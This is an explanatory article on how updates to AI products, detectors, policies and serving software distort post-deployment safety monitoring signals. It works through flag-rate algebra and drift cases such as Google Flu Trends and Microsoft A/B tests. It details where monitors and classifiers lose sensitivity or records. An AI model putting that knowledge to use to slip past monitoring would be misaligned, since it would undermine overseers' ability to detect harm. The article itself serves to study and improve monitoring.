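# How product and model updates change the signals used to monitor AI safety

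## What monitoring signals measure and how an update can move them

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system once people are using it. Developers test a chatbot or an agent (a model that carries out tasks, such as running commands on a computer) before release, but they do so in controlled settings, and a model can answer the same request differently each time. So companies also collect evidence from real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on the views of about 200 outside experts and of specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Participants agreed that such monitoring is necessary, but the report found no trusted standards for doing it. Participants also said that it is often unclear what to measure, and that monitoring has to keep adapting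 to vendors' rapid releases.

A monitoring signal is a quantity that an operator records from a product in use and treats as evidence about the product's safety. The operator is usually also the company that updates the product, and its updates can change the data. This is called platform-driven drift, and the best-known case is Google Flu Trends, Google's attempt to estimate flu from search queries. An update causes a signal break when it changes the relation between the signal and what the signal is meant to measure. The signal may then fall while the harm stays the same, or stay level while the harm grows.

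### Three kinds of signal

Usage telemetry is the record a product keeps of its use, such as sessions, turns, clicks and features opened. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, and the answers are recorded. Users approve 97% of these prompts and reject 3%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic grants that most of the commands are probably routine, but takes the figure as a sign that many people click without reading. How many do so can't be determined from the telemetry alone, since careful users facing safe commands would also approve nearly everything. To investigate, Anthropic had a vendor swap one prompt for a clearly dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% of them refused it.

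A classifier flag is a mark that an automated detector puts on a conversation, an output or a model's internal state. For example, OpenAI's detectors may flag a conversation in which someone appears to be planning violence with ChatGPT's help. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among the tools that do this.

A user report is a complaint, rating or harm report that a user chooses to send. For example, someone who receives a shared ChatGPT conversation and finds it harmful can report it, according to OpenAI's help page on problematic content. These reports are hard to interpret because users choose whether to send them. Participants in workshops described by Rao and colleagues warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, and users may report nothing if the process is a burden or they do not know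 it exists.

### From a conversation to a line on a dashboard

Suppose a user spends six messages getting a chat assistant to help plan an attack on a former colleague. The harm has occurred, but no monitoring metric has changed yet. A detector first has to catch it, and each message may look innocent on its own. In a 2026 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI notes that signals of risk can be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary talk. If the detector flags the conversation, a trained reviewer at OpenAI assesses it in context and decides whether it breaks the rules, needs a closer look or can be dismissed.

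Then a person or software has to record the result where the dashboard can read it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering agent at their own company, Lumivate, where a language model judged machine-generated test conversations. In 220 of these conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs. Of these notes, 114 concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart, and the judge filed 113 of those under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no category for such faults. None of the 125 notes became a recorded failure. The pass/fail check that the company relied on did not use the judge's scores. In one batch of 100 conversations, it reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

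The last step is to divide the number of flags by a measure of usage, such as users or messages, because a raw count would rise with the number of users. The choice of denominator can change the result substantially. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The per-user rate is seven times the per-message rate in the first case and five times in the second, so no fixed factor converts one into the other.

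### The flag rate

Four quantities link the harm to the number on the dashboard. Prevalence, written π, is the true share of conversations that contain the harm. Sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful conversations that the detector catches; machine-learning papers also call it recall. The false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless conversations that the detector wrongly flags. The recording rate, r, is the share of flags that reach the count. Then:

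observed flag rate = r × [π × s + (1 − π) × f]

The first product inside the brackets is the correct flags and the second is the false alarms. Apart from r, the equation comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment. Chen, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, apply the same algebra to language models that grade other models. Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, here with r included:

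π = (observed flag rate ÷ r − f) ÷ (s − f)

If a product has a prevalence of 0.2% and loses no records, and its detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05%, then 200 of every 100,000 conversations are harmful and the detector catches 160 of them. It also flags about 50 of the 99,800 harmless ones, for a total of about 210 flags, or a flag rate of 0.21%. Subtracting the false positive rate from the flag rate leaves 0.16%, and dividing that by 0.7995 (the sensitivity minus the false positive rate) gives the true prevalence of 0.2%.

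Using a single r in the formula assumes that correct flags and false alarms go missing equally often, but real losses may be uneven. When Anthropic graded flagged Claude Code sessions for harm, it drew them only from accounts that had opted in to data use. If people who opt in use the product differently from people who don't, no single value of r describes the losses.

When a harm is rare, even a small f can produce most of the flags. OpenAI gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A test that caught every case and wrongly flagged 0.1% of healthy people would still produce about ten false alarms for every true one. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic's classifier for blocking risky actions by the coding agent wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed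 17% of 52 real dangerous actions. At that false positive rate, the block rate would be 0.4% even if the agent never did anything dangerous.

If the block rate were 0.3%, the correction would return a prevalence of about −0.12%, which is impossible. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, a calculator for disease surveys, warns that an estimate below zero or above one does not fit the assumed error rates. This check is useful, but it works only when the assumed rates are badly off, and it misses any wrong estimate between zero and one.

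The correction works when prevalence changes but s and f stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested it on 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers, allowing the mix of cases to differ between the data used to measure the judge's errors and the data under study. The average size of the bias stayed below 0.007.

### One reading, several explanations

Suppose the operator then ships an update and the flag rate drops from 0.21% to 0.105%. The product may have become safer, but other changes could also halve the rate. The table shows three changes that would each produce the new rate on their own, with counts per 100,000 conversations.

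| What changed | Harmful conversations | Correct flags counted | False alarms counted | Flag rate | Harmful conversations absent from the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before the update) | 200 | 160 | 50 | 0.21% | 40 |
| Prevalence fell to about 0.069% | 69 | 55 | 50 | 0.105% | 14 |
| Sensitivity fell to about 0.275 | 200 | 55 | 50 | 0.105% | 145 |
| Half the records were lost | 200 | 80 | 25 | 0.105% | 120 |

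The observed rate gives one equation, but after an update, prevalence, s, f and r may all be unknown. An operator who keeps using the old values of s, f and r will calculate a prevalence of 0.069% in all three cases, so the calculation can't show which one occurred. That figure is correct if the harm fell, but wrong by a factor of almost three if the detector lost half its sensitivity or logs were missing.

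Reading the flagged conversations helps a little. Before the update, about 76% of the flags were correct. Losing half the records would leave that share unchanged, while a fall in either prevalence or sensitivity would lower it to about 52%. Reviewing the flags therefore cannot distinguish a real improvement from a less sensitive detector. That requires a labelled audit that includes unflagged conversations, in which people or a trusted procedure judge a random sample of all traffic.

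The flag rate can also stay the same when prevalence changes. If prevalence doubled to 0.4% while sensitivity halved to 0.40, the flag rate would stay at 0.21%.

An update can also change the flag rate by changing the denominator. If the new version starts a new conversation whenever a user returns after a break, instead of continuing the previous one, the product might count 200,000 conversations for the same amount of use. The same 210 flags would then give a rate of 0.105%, with no change in the harm, the detector or the logs. An influx of harmless new use also lowers the rate. In that case, the share of harmful conversations really does fall, but the same number of people are harmed.

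### Which updates touch which terms

A change to the interface can shift prevalence by attracting different users or requests, and it can change what the product counts as a conversation. It can also change sensitivity when people do the detecting. The testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so a design that asks for permission more often may lead users to make worse decisions.

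Wording can affect automated detectors too. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists under six prompt wordings, and used one fixed scorer to mark unsupported claims. The scorer's overall F1 (a combined measure of precision and sensitivity) was 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one wording to 33.3% under another. Those rates rest on only 48 responses per wording, and a statistical test did not rule out that they were equal. A larger comparison on 300 matched cases is more persuasive. The gap between two wordings was 9.3 percentage points according to the scorer, but 2.3 according to the reference rater, itself a language model. For another pair of wordings, a Rogan-Gladen correction gave an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so even when we know that s and f may have changed,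 we may not have enough labels to correct the estimate.

A new default setting affects most users because most people never change their defaults. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans have started in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Rejected permission prompts per session should fall, since few prompts remain to reject. Blocked commands should rise, because in Anthropic's experiment the classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while testers had stopped 13.6% of them. Replacing the user with a classifier as the detector changed both s and f. A default can also change the outputs themselves. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's standard reasoning effort from high to medium, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that most users kept the new setting even after the company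 made the alternative easier to find. Users complained that the product seemed less intelligent, although the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, had not changed.

New weights are supposed to change prevalence. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 cut responses that fell short of its mental-health guidelines by 65% in recent traffic. A count of bad replies can fall after such an update even if just as many users arrive in distress. But new weights also change the kind of text that an unchanged detector has to classify. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same AI judge grade biology answers from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The quantity s − f, the divisor in the correction, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7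 points behind, and a correction that used one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The same mechanism can affect safety monitoring, but the size of the error there can't be inferred from this result, because the judge was grading correctness rather than harm, and two models from different companies may well differ more than two versions of one model. Activation probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, face the same problem more directly, since new weights change those activations.

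Serving software routes requests, stores recent context and runs the model on particular chips. Faults in this software can raise the prevalence of bad outputs even when the model hasn't changed. InfoQ (2025) reported on three overlapping faults at Anthropic, one of which misrouted requests and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 traffic in its worst hour. Symptoms differed between platforms, so user reports pointed to no single cause. Serving changes can also reduce r, because logs from a system spread over many machines are hard to combine, which Rao and colleagues list as a barrier to monitoring.

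An update to the detector changes s and f by design. Anthropic's action classifier has a fast first stage and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one flags. The first stage alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second stage added, those figures are 0.4% and 17%. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, adding the second stage would cut the block rate nearly eighteenfold, from about 8.6% to about 0.48%, with no change in the agent's behavior.

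The written policy is the least visible of the six. It defines the harm, so revising it can change π immediately, even if no one acts differently. It also changes s and f, because both depend on which conversations count as harmful. If the dashboard shows confirmed violations instead of raw flags, a new rule for reviewers changes r as well. OpenAI says it keeps revising its detection methods, review processes and escalation criteria, and warns that its future mental-health figures may not be directly comparable with past ones.

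In practice, these changes arrive together. The reduced reasoning effort lasted until April 7, 2026, and a caching fault that made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning ran from March 26 to April 10. On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and added an instruction to Claude Code telling the model to write less. It withdrew the instruction four days later, after wider tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, and Anthropic says it initially had trouble distinguishing the resulting complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

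## Platform-driven drift and the case of Google Flu Trends

Drift is platform-driven if the series would have looked different had the operator left the product alone. This includes drift caused by real improvements. If an update makes a chatbot refuse more requests for help with violence, the count of harmful replies correctly falls, so platform-driven drift doesn't always mean a signal break.

### Neighbouring kinds of change

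In the *Drifting* section of *Bit by Bit*, the sociologist Matthew Salganik describes three kinds of change that spoil long data series. Population drift is a change in who uses a system. During the 2012 US presidential election, the share of political tweets written by women varied from day to day, so an apparent change of mood on Twitter could have been a change in who was tweeting. Behavioural drift is a change in how people use the system. In 2013, protesters in Turkey largely stopped using their hashtags once everyone knew the topic, so hashtag counts fell while the protests intensified. System drift is a change in the system itself, as when Facebook raised the length limit on status updates.

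Platform-driven drift is similar to system drift, but it is defined by its cause. Population or behavioural drift is platform-driven when the operator causes it, for example through a redesign that attracts new users or changes existing users' habits. The same drift is not platform-driven when news or fashion causes it.

A fixed design can also distort data without any drift. Unusually many Facebook users once had about 20 friends, because Facebook urged people with few connections to add friends until they reached that number. The section *Algorithmically confounded* in *Bit by Bit* uses this example to show how designers' goals create patterns in behavioural data. The distortion turns into drift only when the designers change the rule. If Facebook had raised its target to 30, a researcher might have concluded that people were becoming more sociable.

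Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, attribute part of the system's error to changes in Google's search engine. The group calls this "blue team" dynamics, in which a service provider alters the data in the course of running its business. Under "red team" dynamics, the people being observed alter the data for their own gain. For example, political campaigns tried to make their candidates trend on Twitter after learning that journalists were watching it. The group saw no sign of such manipulation in the flu data.

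Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, because the pressure to meet the target distorts the measure. Platform-driven drift can happen without that pressure. Google's search engineers, for example, had no evident reason to care how their work affected a flu estimate. The two can also occur together, for instance if a company keeps adjusting a product until its flag count falls.

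### What Google Flu Trends estimated

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes a weekly figure for the percentage of doctor visits that involve a flu-like illness. The data come from nearly 3,000 healthcare providers, and the figure comes out one to two weeks late. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, launched Google Flu Trends in November 2008 to supply it sooner.

Google's engineers took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States, compared the weekly frequency of each with the CDC's figures for 2003 to 2007, and kept the 45 that matched best. Copeland, Romano and colleagues, in *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account from 2013, describe the model as a straight line fitted to those queries:

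estimated percentage of visits = a + b × (flu-related searches ÷ all searches)

Dividing by all searches removes the effect of growth in Google's overall traffic. The constant b converts the resulting share of searches into an estimate of illness, so the formula works only while a given amount of flu corresponds to the same share of searches. Google refitted the model in September 2009 and then did not change it for almost four years, because it had performed well.

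Google refitted the model after the original version failed. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the original and refitted versions with official data over ten flu seasons. The table gives the national results. R² measures how closely two series rise and fall together, with 1 as a perfect match. Excess illness is illness above the normal level for the time of year.

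| Period | Model | R² | Google's excess illness ÷ official excess illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 (swine flu, first wave) | Original | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Autumn 2009 (swine flu, second wave) | Updated | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Winter 2012–13 | Updated | 0.90 | 2.68 |

In spring 2009, Google's estimates rose and fell in the right weeks but by far too little, capturing about 3% of the pandemic's excess illness. In 2012–13, the timing was again right, but the changes were far too large. The correlation was high both times. Engineers at Google and the CDC had judged the original model by its correlations and concluded that it performed well during the pandemic.

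Lazer and colleagues found that Google's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 21, 2011 to September 1, 2013. For the week starting January 13, 2013, Google estimated 10.56% and the CDC reported 4.52%. Copeland and colleagues treated that winter as the anomaly because the largest national error until then had been 1.13 percentage points, in the first week of 2012. But the CDC's figure for that week was only 1.74%, so Google's estimate was already about 65% too high. Google quietly shut the service down on August 20, 2015, as Duclos (2019) recounts in *Algorithmic futures*.

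### Did changes to Google Search cause the errors?

Lazer's group suspected two search features. In June 2011 Google began to suggest additional related searches. Someone who searched for flu and then clicked on a suggested search for flu treatments would make two flu-related searches instead of one. In February 2012 *Improving health searches, because your health matters* (Zeiger, 2012) announced that a search for symptoms would often bring up a list of possible conditions. Someone who typed "fever" and "cough" could now click on flu, and then on the common cold to compare them. These extra clicks would raise flu's share of all searches, and with b fixed the model would estimate more doctor visits even if no more people were ill.

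The group also found some evidence in the searches themselves, using Google Correlate, a public tool that found searches whose volume followed a given series. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell a cold from the flu, closely tracked the errors in Google's estimates. The two features would plausibly have encouraged those searches.

This evidence is circumstantial, and some of it fits the explanation poorly. *Organizing lists of related searches* (Provine, 2011) announced the June feature with examples such as Greek philosophers, Van Gogh's paintings, film casts and cruciferous vegetables, and mentioned neither flu nor medicine. The February feature arrived too late to explain an estimate that was 65% too high in the first week of January 2012. The direction of its effect is also uncertain. People already tended to search for symptoms and then for a condition, and Search Engine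 Land's *Google connecting the dots between symptoms and conditions* (2012) described the feature as compressing those two or three steps into one. The list may therefore have replaced searches as well as prompted them.

Google also made many other changes to search. Its post *The evolution of search in six minutes* (2011) puts the total at roughly 500 improvements in a typical year, and *Search quality highlights* (2012) lists 40 for February 2012 alone, including work on related searches and autocomplete. With so many changes, almost any error will follow one that could plausibly have caused it, so timing is weak evidence of cause. But the number of changes also makes it easy to believe that one of the less noticed ones mattered.

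Google blamed news coverage for its high flu estimates in 2012–13. Its engineers already knew that coverage could increase searches, because traffic on one of the model's queries had risen at once when *The New York Times* printed it in 2008. They had built filters to remove such spikes, which usually lasted three to seven days, but the 2012–13 surge lasted all season. Duclos describes a loop in which alarming news prompted searches, the searches raised Google's estimates, and the estimates led to more alarming news. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* supports the general mechanism, reporting a peak in flu searches that coincided with COVID-19 coverage and had no counterpart in the CDC's data on flu-like illness.

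Lazer and colleagues call the media explanation "tenuous". They argue that coverage in 2012–13 was probably no heavier than during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 or the swine flu pandemic of 2009, and that the updated model had performed adequately in both. Google's chart of news volume appears to begin in 2010, so it leaves out both episodes. Their objection is weaker than it looks, because Google fitted the updated model to data from September 2003 to September 2009, which included bird flu and the first wave of swine flu. Of the two episodes, only the autumn wave of 2009 tested the model on new data, and Google's estimates for it were too low. Their other objection is harder to answer, because a media panic in one winter can't explain why the estimates had been too high since August 2011.

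Overfitting is another possible explanation. The engineers had 50 million queries to choose from and only 1,152 data points to match, so some queries were bound to fit by chance or because they follow the seasons. They had to remove searches about high school basketball by hand. Overfitting explains the 2009 failure well, because a model that partly detects winter would miss a pandemic that starts in April. It explains the later overestimates less well, because chance matches that stop working should push the estimates down about as often as up.

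When Copeland and colleagues refitted the old model to data from 2003 to 2012, its estimate for the worst week fell from 10.56% to 8.21%, which removed about two fifths of the error. If people's search habits had changed permanently in 2011, the refit should have corrected for only part of the change, because most of the nine years of data came from before it. The remaining three fifths of the error looks more specific to the winter of 2012–13. Media alarm therefore probably caused much of that winter's error, while some earlier and more lasting change had already pushed the estimates up. Google's own updates could plausibly explain the earlier change, but no one outside the company could confirm it. Olson and colleagues could not diagnose the errors because Google kept the search terms secret, and *Bit by Bit* calls the platform's influence only "one possible explanation", which is hard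 to assess while the search algorithm is proprietary.

### Correcting the estimates without knowing the cause

Lazer's group also measured how much information the faulty estimates still contained. They used the mean absolute error, the average distance from the CDC's figure in percentage points. Google's estimates alone had an error of 0.486, while a simple forecast from the CDC's older figures and the time of year had an error of 0.311. A model that combined Google's estimates with the CDC data had an error of 0.232, about a quarter lower than the forecast without Google.

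The combined model worked because Google's errors persisted. If the estimate was far too high two weeks ago, it is probably too high now, and the latest known gap between the estimate and the CDC's figure shows roughly how much to subtract. The searches therefore still contained useful information about flu after the estimates had drifted, and an analyst could recover it without finding out whether a search feature, the media or a bad choice of queries had caused the error. But the method needs a regular independent measurement soon after each estimate. A company that monitors a chatbot has nothing like the CDC's weekly figure unless it pays for regular labelled audits.

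Google's own fix was less successful. In 2013 it changed the model to dampen spikes caused by media coverage and to weight each query separately. Lazer and colleagues found that the estimates for the following season were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, with a peak about 30% above the CDC's. The errors still ran in long stretches, so Google could have used past errors to correct later estimates, but it still wasn't doing so.

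Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, think the system's reputation is worse than it deserves. Most critics had compared Google's estimates with the final official figures. But doctors' reports arrive late and the CDC revises its numbers for weeks, so health officials at the time had only preliminary figures, which also contain errors. Kandula and Shaman corrected each estimate using the previous three weeks of official and Google data. Excluding 2012–13, this cut the mean squared error by 44%, making the estimates more accurate than the preliminary official figures. In 2012–13, the error fell from 5.753 to 0.617, a cut of 89% (80% in their abstract), but the corrected estimates were still less accurate than the CDC's preliminary figures that year. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* describes a model that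 allows for changes in how people search and corrects itself over time. The model outperformed the last version of Google Flu Trends despite using low-quality public search data.

### Clearer cases at Meta and Wikipedia

The operator's role in Google's flu errors remains unproven. In two other cases, the operator certainly changed something, and the dispute is about how the change affected other people's conclusions.

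In 2023 a team of academics working with Meta published experiments on social media during the 2020 US election. The University of Texas at Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) reported that changing the algorithm affected what people saw but not their political attitudes. One experiment compared Facebook's usual ranked feed, the control, with a chronological feed. But at the start of November 2020, during the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break glass" changes to the ranked feed to push down untrustworthy news. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, whose lead author is Chhandak Bagchi of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, showed that these changes reduced misinformation in the control group. Courthouse News reported the researchers' estimate that the changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24%.

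The comparison between the groups remains valid for the feed Meta was running in those weeks, since users were assigned at random. But the results can't be assumed to hold for Facebook's normal feed, and a reader could easily conclude that the normal ranking limits misinformation more than it does. The original study warned that a different ranking system might give different results, but it did not report the 63 changes. The criticism applies more to the findings on what people saw than to the finding on attitudes.

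The other case concerns Wikipedia's count of human page views, which journalists and researchers use to track its readership. In May 2025, Wikipedia's operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, noticed a surge of apparently human traffic from Brazil and traced it to bots designed to evade detection. It updated its detection rules and, Search Engine Journal reported, reclassified the traffic from March through August. Until then, human visits had not seemed to be falling. Under the new rules, they were about 8% lower than a year earlier, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. The foundation believes that AI search and social media are drawing readers away.

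The new rules are surely more accurate, but they complicate the comparison with 2024. The chart in Computing shows revised figures only from April 2025, which suggests that the foundation compared revised months with unrevised ones. If the old rules counted some disguised bots as readers in 2024, the true fall in readership is smaller than 8%. Finding out how much smaller would require applying the new rules to the old logs.

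Wikipedia's traffic figures can also jump for reasons that nobody has identified. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Sudden traffic increase on 1 November 2025*, volunteers reported a simultaneous rise across Wikipedias in languages that use the Latin script, and one complained that it was making their statistics unreliable. Other companies' products can inflate the figures too. Pew Research Center (2026) left Cleopatra out of its ranking of popular articles because Google's voice assistant had increased her page views by using her as an example query. This isn't strictly platform-driven drift, because Google doesn't run Wikipedia, but it misleads readers in the same way.

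### The general argument

These cases suggest an argument that applies to any signal from a product that its operator keeps changing:

1. To read a trend in a signal, one has to assume that the signal's meaning stays fixed.
2. The operator keeps changing the product that generates the signal.
3. Those changes tend to coincide with the moments that one wants to judge.
4. So a trend that crosses a release can't be read from the signal alone.

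A signal's meaning doesn't have to stay fixed, as long as someone keeps measuring how it changes. The corrected flu estimates worked this way, but every correction relied on the CDC's figures, so the signal still could not be read alone.

Google does change search constantly, but this may matter less than it seems. At its usual pace, Google would have made about 1,000 improvements to search in the two years after September 2009, and its flu estimates stayed fairly accurate for most of that time. Most updates evidently don't affect a given signal, so the number of releases is a poor guide to the number of breaks. An analyst who distrusted every figure after every update would discard a lot of good data. However, analysts can usually identify the harmless updates only afterwards, by comparing the signal with other data.

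The premise that varies most between uses is that the platform changes at the same time as the thing being studied. Flu seasons don't follow Google's release schedule, so someone studying ten winters could hope that the effects of many small updates would roughly cancel out. Meta, however, introduced its emergency measures in response to the election under study. With AI products, the update is often itself the subject of study, since people want to know whether the new version is safer than the old one. An operator can reduce the coincidence by giving the new version to only some users at first, or by keeping both versions in service for a time.

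Even where all three premises hold, the conclusion needs a limit, because a rise in confirmed flags is easier to interpret than a fall. In the earlier example, the detector flags 210 of every 100,000 conversations, 160 of them correctly, and the true prevalence is 0.2%. Suppose the detector flags 2,100 per 100,000 after a release, and reviewers applying the same policy as before confirm 1,600. Then at least 1.6% of conversations are harmful, eight times the old prevalence, even if the detector's sensitivity has changed. A drop in confirmed flags would not show that harm had fallen, because a less sensitive detector could produce the same drop.

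## How metrics break in online experiments

Companies often give a new version to only some users at first and compare them with the rest over the same days. The standard form of this comparison is an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to a control group, which keeps the existing product, or a treatment group, which gets the change. News, holidays and other releases then affect both groups alike. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes twelve ways people misread the results of these tests at Microsoft, which was running thousands of them a year.

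Most of the tests measured clicks, page loads and calls rather than harm. They still provide the best-documented examples of signals breaking, because random assignment determines in advance what some quantities should be. If a company sends half its users to each group, about half of the recorded users should come from each. A 4% drop in a product's user count after an ordinary release could be due to a holiday, a rival's launch or missing data, but a holiday can't explain why one group in an A/B test is 4% smaller than the other.

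### Missing users

OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking app, showed new users three introductory screens, and its developers tested showing only one. *Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss* (Gupchup, Schneider and colleagues, 2019) reports that first-time users who saw one screen appeared to use the app less, but their group also contained about 4% more users than the three-screen group. A bug in the three-screen version had stopped the app from reporting people who gave up during the introduction. The three-screen group was therefore missing its least interested users, which made its engagement look too high. Among all OneNote users, there was no such imbalance, and engagement appeared higher with one screen. When the developers fixed the bug and repeated the test, they found no improvement among either first-time users or all users.

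A sample ratio mismatch is a gap between the planned split of users and the recorded one. Analysts look for it with a chi-square test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. This probability depends on the number of users as well as the percentage gap. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 10,000 to 10,400 about once in 200 tests, but would almost never produce one as uneven as 100,000 to 104,000. According to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, the company's platform withholds a test's results if the probability is below 0.0005. About 6% of Microsoft's tests had a mismatch. At LinkedIn, the figure was once about 10% among tests that analysed only users who met some condition.

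A filter can also remove real users. The news site MSN increased the number of slides in a picture carousel from 12 to 16, and engagement seemed to fall. The treatment group was also smaller than it should have been. MSN's bot filter counted a high number of different actions as one sign of a bot, and some people did so much in the longer carousel that the filter discarded them. After engineers adjusted the filter, the result showed a large gain. The filter had applied the same rules to both groups, but the update changed how users behaved. An abuse detector on an AI product could fail in the same way if a new agent feature led ordinary users to send requests at a rate that used to indicate a bot.

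Analysts sometimes create a mismatch themselves by dividing users according to something that happened during the test. In a test of a new ranking method at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, sessions per user rose both among people who saw extra links under a search result and among people who didn't, but did not rise significantly overall. The new ranking showed the links to fewer people. Those who no longer saw them were less active than the people who still did but more active than the people who never had, so their move from the first group to the second raised both averages. A safety team could make the same mistake by comparing harm rates within "medical conversations" if an update changed which conversations received that label.

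### Changed events and denominators

The two groups in an experiment can contain the right number of users and still produce different sets of events. When MSN tested a one-line code change that opened links in a new browser tab, the home page's average load time rose by 8.32%. People in the control group returned to the home page with the back button, which reloaded it quickly from the browser's stored copy. People in the treatment group still had the home page open in its old tab, so they didn't need to reload it. That group recorded 7.8% fewer page loads, and the average rose because the missing loads were mostly fast.

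This explanation barely fits the numbers. Removing 7.8% of the loads could raise the average load time by at most 8.46%, and only if those loads took no time. Either the reloads were almost instantaneous or something else also slowed the page a little. Dmitriev and colleagues suggest comparing only the loads that did not involve the back button, which would distinguish the two possibilities. A chatbot's safety figures could shift for a similar reason. If a new version answers likely follow-up questions in its first reply, users no longer need to send many short, harmless messages, and the rate of harm per message rises without any additional harm.

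A change in the denominator also explains why a good result at MSN looked bad. The site moved a module, a block of links on one topic, from near the bottom of its home page to a higher position. The module's click rate (clicks divided by displays) fell by 40% because displays rose by 200% while clicks rose by 74%. Those totals imply a fall of 42%, but the reported figure differs slightly because MSN averaged the click rates of individual users. The click rate of the whole page stayed flat, and revenue rose. Similarly, if a chatbot displayed a crisis-helpline link three times as often, the link could help more people even as its click rate fell. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend always reporting the numerator and denominator alongside the ratio.

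The method of averaging can also change a test's result. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Measure Your App*, compared two ways of calculating 8,338 performance results from 152 tests at Snap, the maker of Snapchat. One pooled all events, which gave heavy users more weight, and the other weighted every user equally. The two methods led to different conclusions about 10% of the time, nearly always because only one of them showed a significant effect. Both showed significant effects but in opposite directions only 13 times, so the choice of method more often affects whether an analyst notices a change than which way the change seems to go.

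### Lost telemetry and the bias formula

Skype, Microsoft's former calling service, asked some users to rate their calls. When it tested a new rating screen, ratings improved by a surprisingly large 8%. But the new version had a bug that stopped it from sending poor ratings, and the two groups' rates of telemetry loss differed by 13%. After Skype fixed the bug and repeated the test, the difference in ratings disappeared. A similar bug could also harm training at an AI company that uses ratings as a reward.

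Suppose the users in each group of an experiment give 80 ratings of 5 and 20 ratings of 1, for an average of 4.20. If the new version fails to send 13 of the 1s, the remaining 87 ratings average 4.68. The update then seems to have raised satisfaction by 0.48 points, even though both groups gave the same ratings.

Gupchup and colleagues express the error as a sum of two terms:

bias = β_L × [E(L|T=1) − E(L|T=0)] + β_int × E(L|T=1)

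Here T is 1 for the treatment group and 0 for the control group, and L is 1 for a lost record and 0 for one that arrives. E(L|T=1) is the share of the treatment group's records that are lost, and E(L|T=0) is the same share for the control group. β_L is the average difference between lost records and those that arrive. β_int is how much the update's effect on lost records exceeds its effect on those that arrive.

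In the invented example, the lost ratings average 1 and the surviving ones 4.68, so β_L is −3.68. The treatment group loses 13% of its ratings and the control group loses none. If β_int is zero, the bias is −3.68 × 0.13, or −0.48. The formula gives the amount to add to the recorded difference to get the true one, so a positive false gain produces a negative bias. Adding −0.48 to the recorded gain of 0.48 gives a true difference of zero.

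The product with β_L is called correlation bias, and it appears when the update changes how much data goes missing. In one Skype test of settings for video calls on slow connections, the settings that allowed video under worse conditions also lost more records. The highest and lowest loss rates differed by only 0.7%, but this was enough to invalidate the comparison because the lost records came disproportionately from bad calls.

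The product with β_int is called interaction bias, and it can occur even when both groups lose data at the same rate. Suppose each group loses the ratings for 10% of its calls, and the update improves those calls by one point but leaves all others unchanged. The true average gain is 0.1, but the recorded gain is zero. Interaction bias is much harder to notice than correlation bias, which analysts can detect from unequal loss rates, though they may be unable to correct it afterwards.

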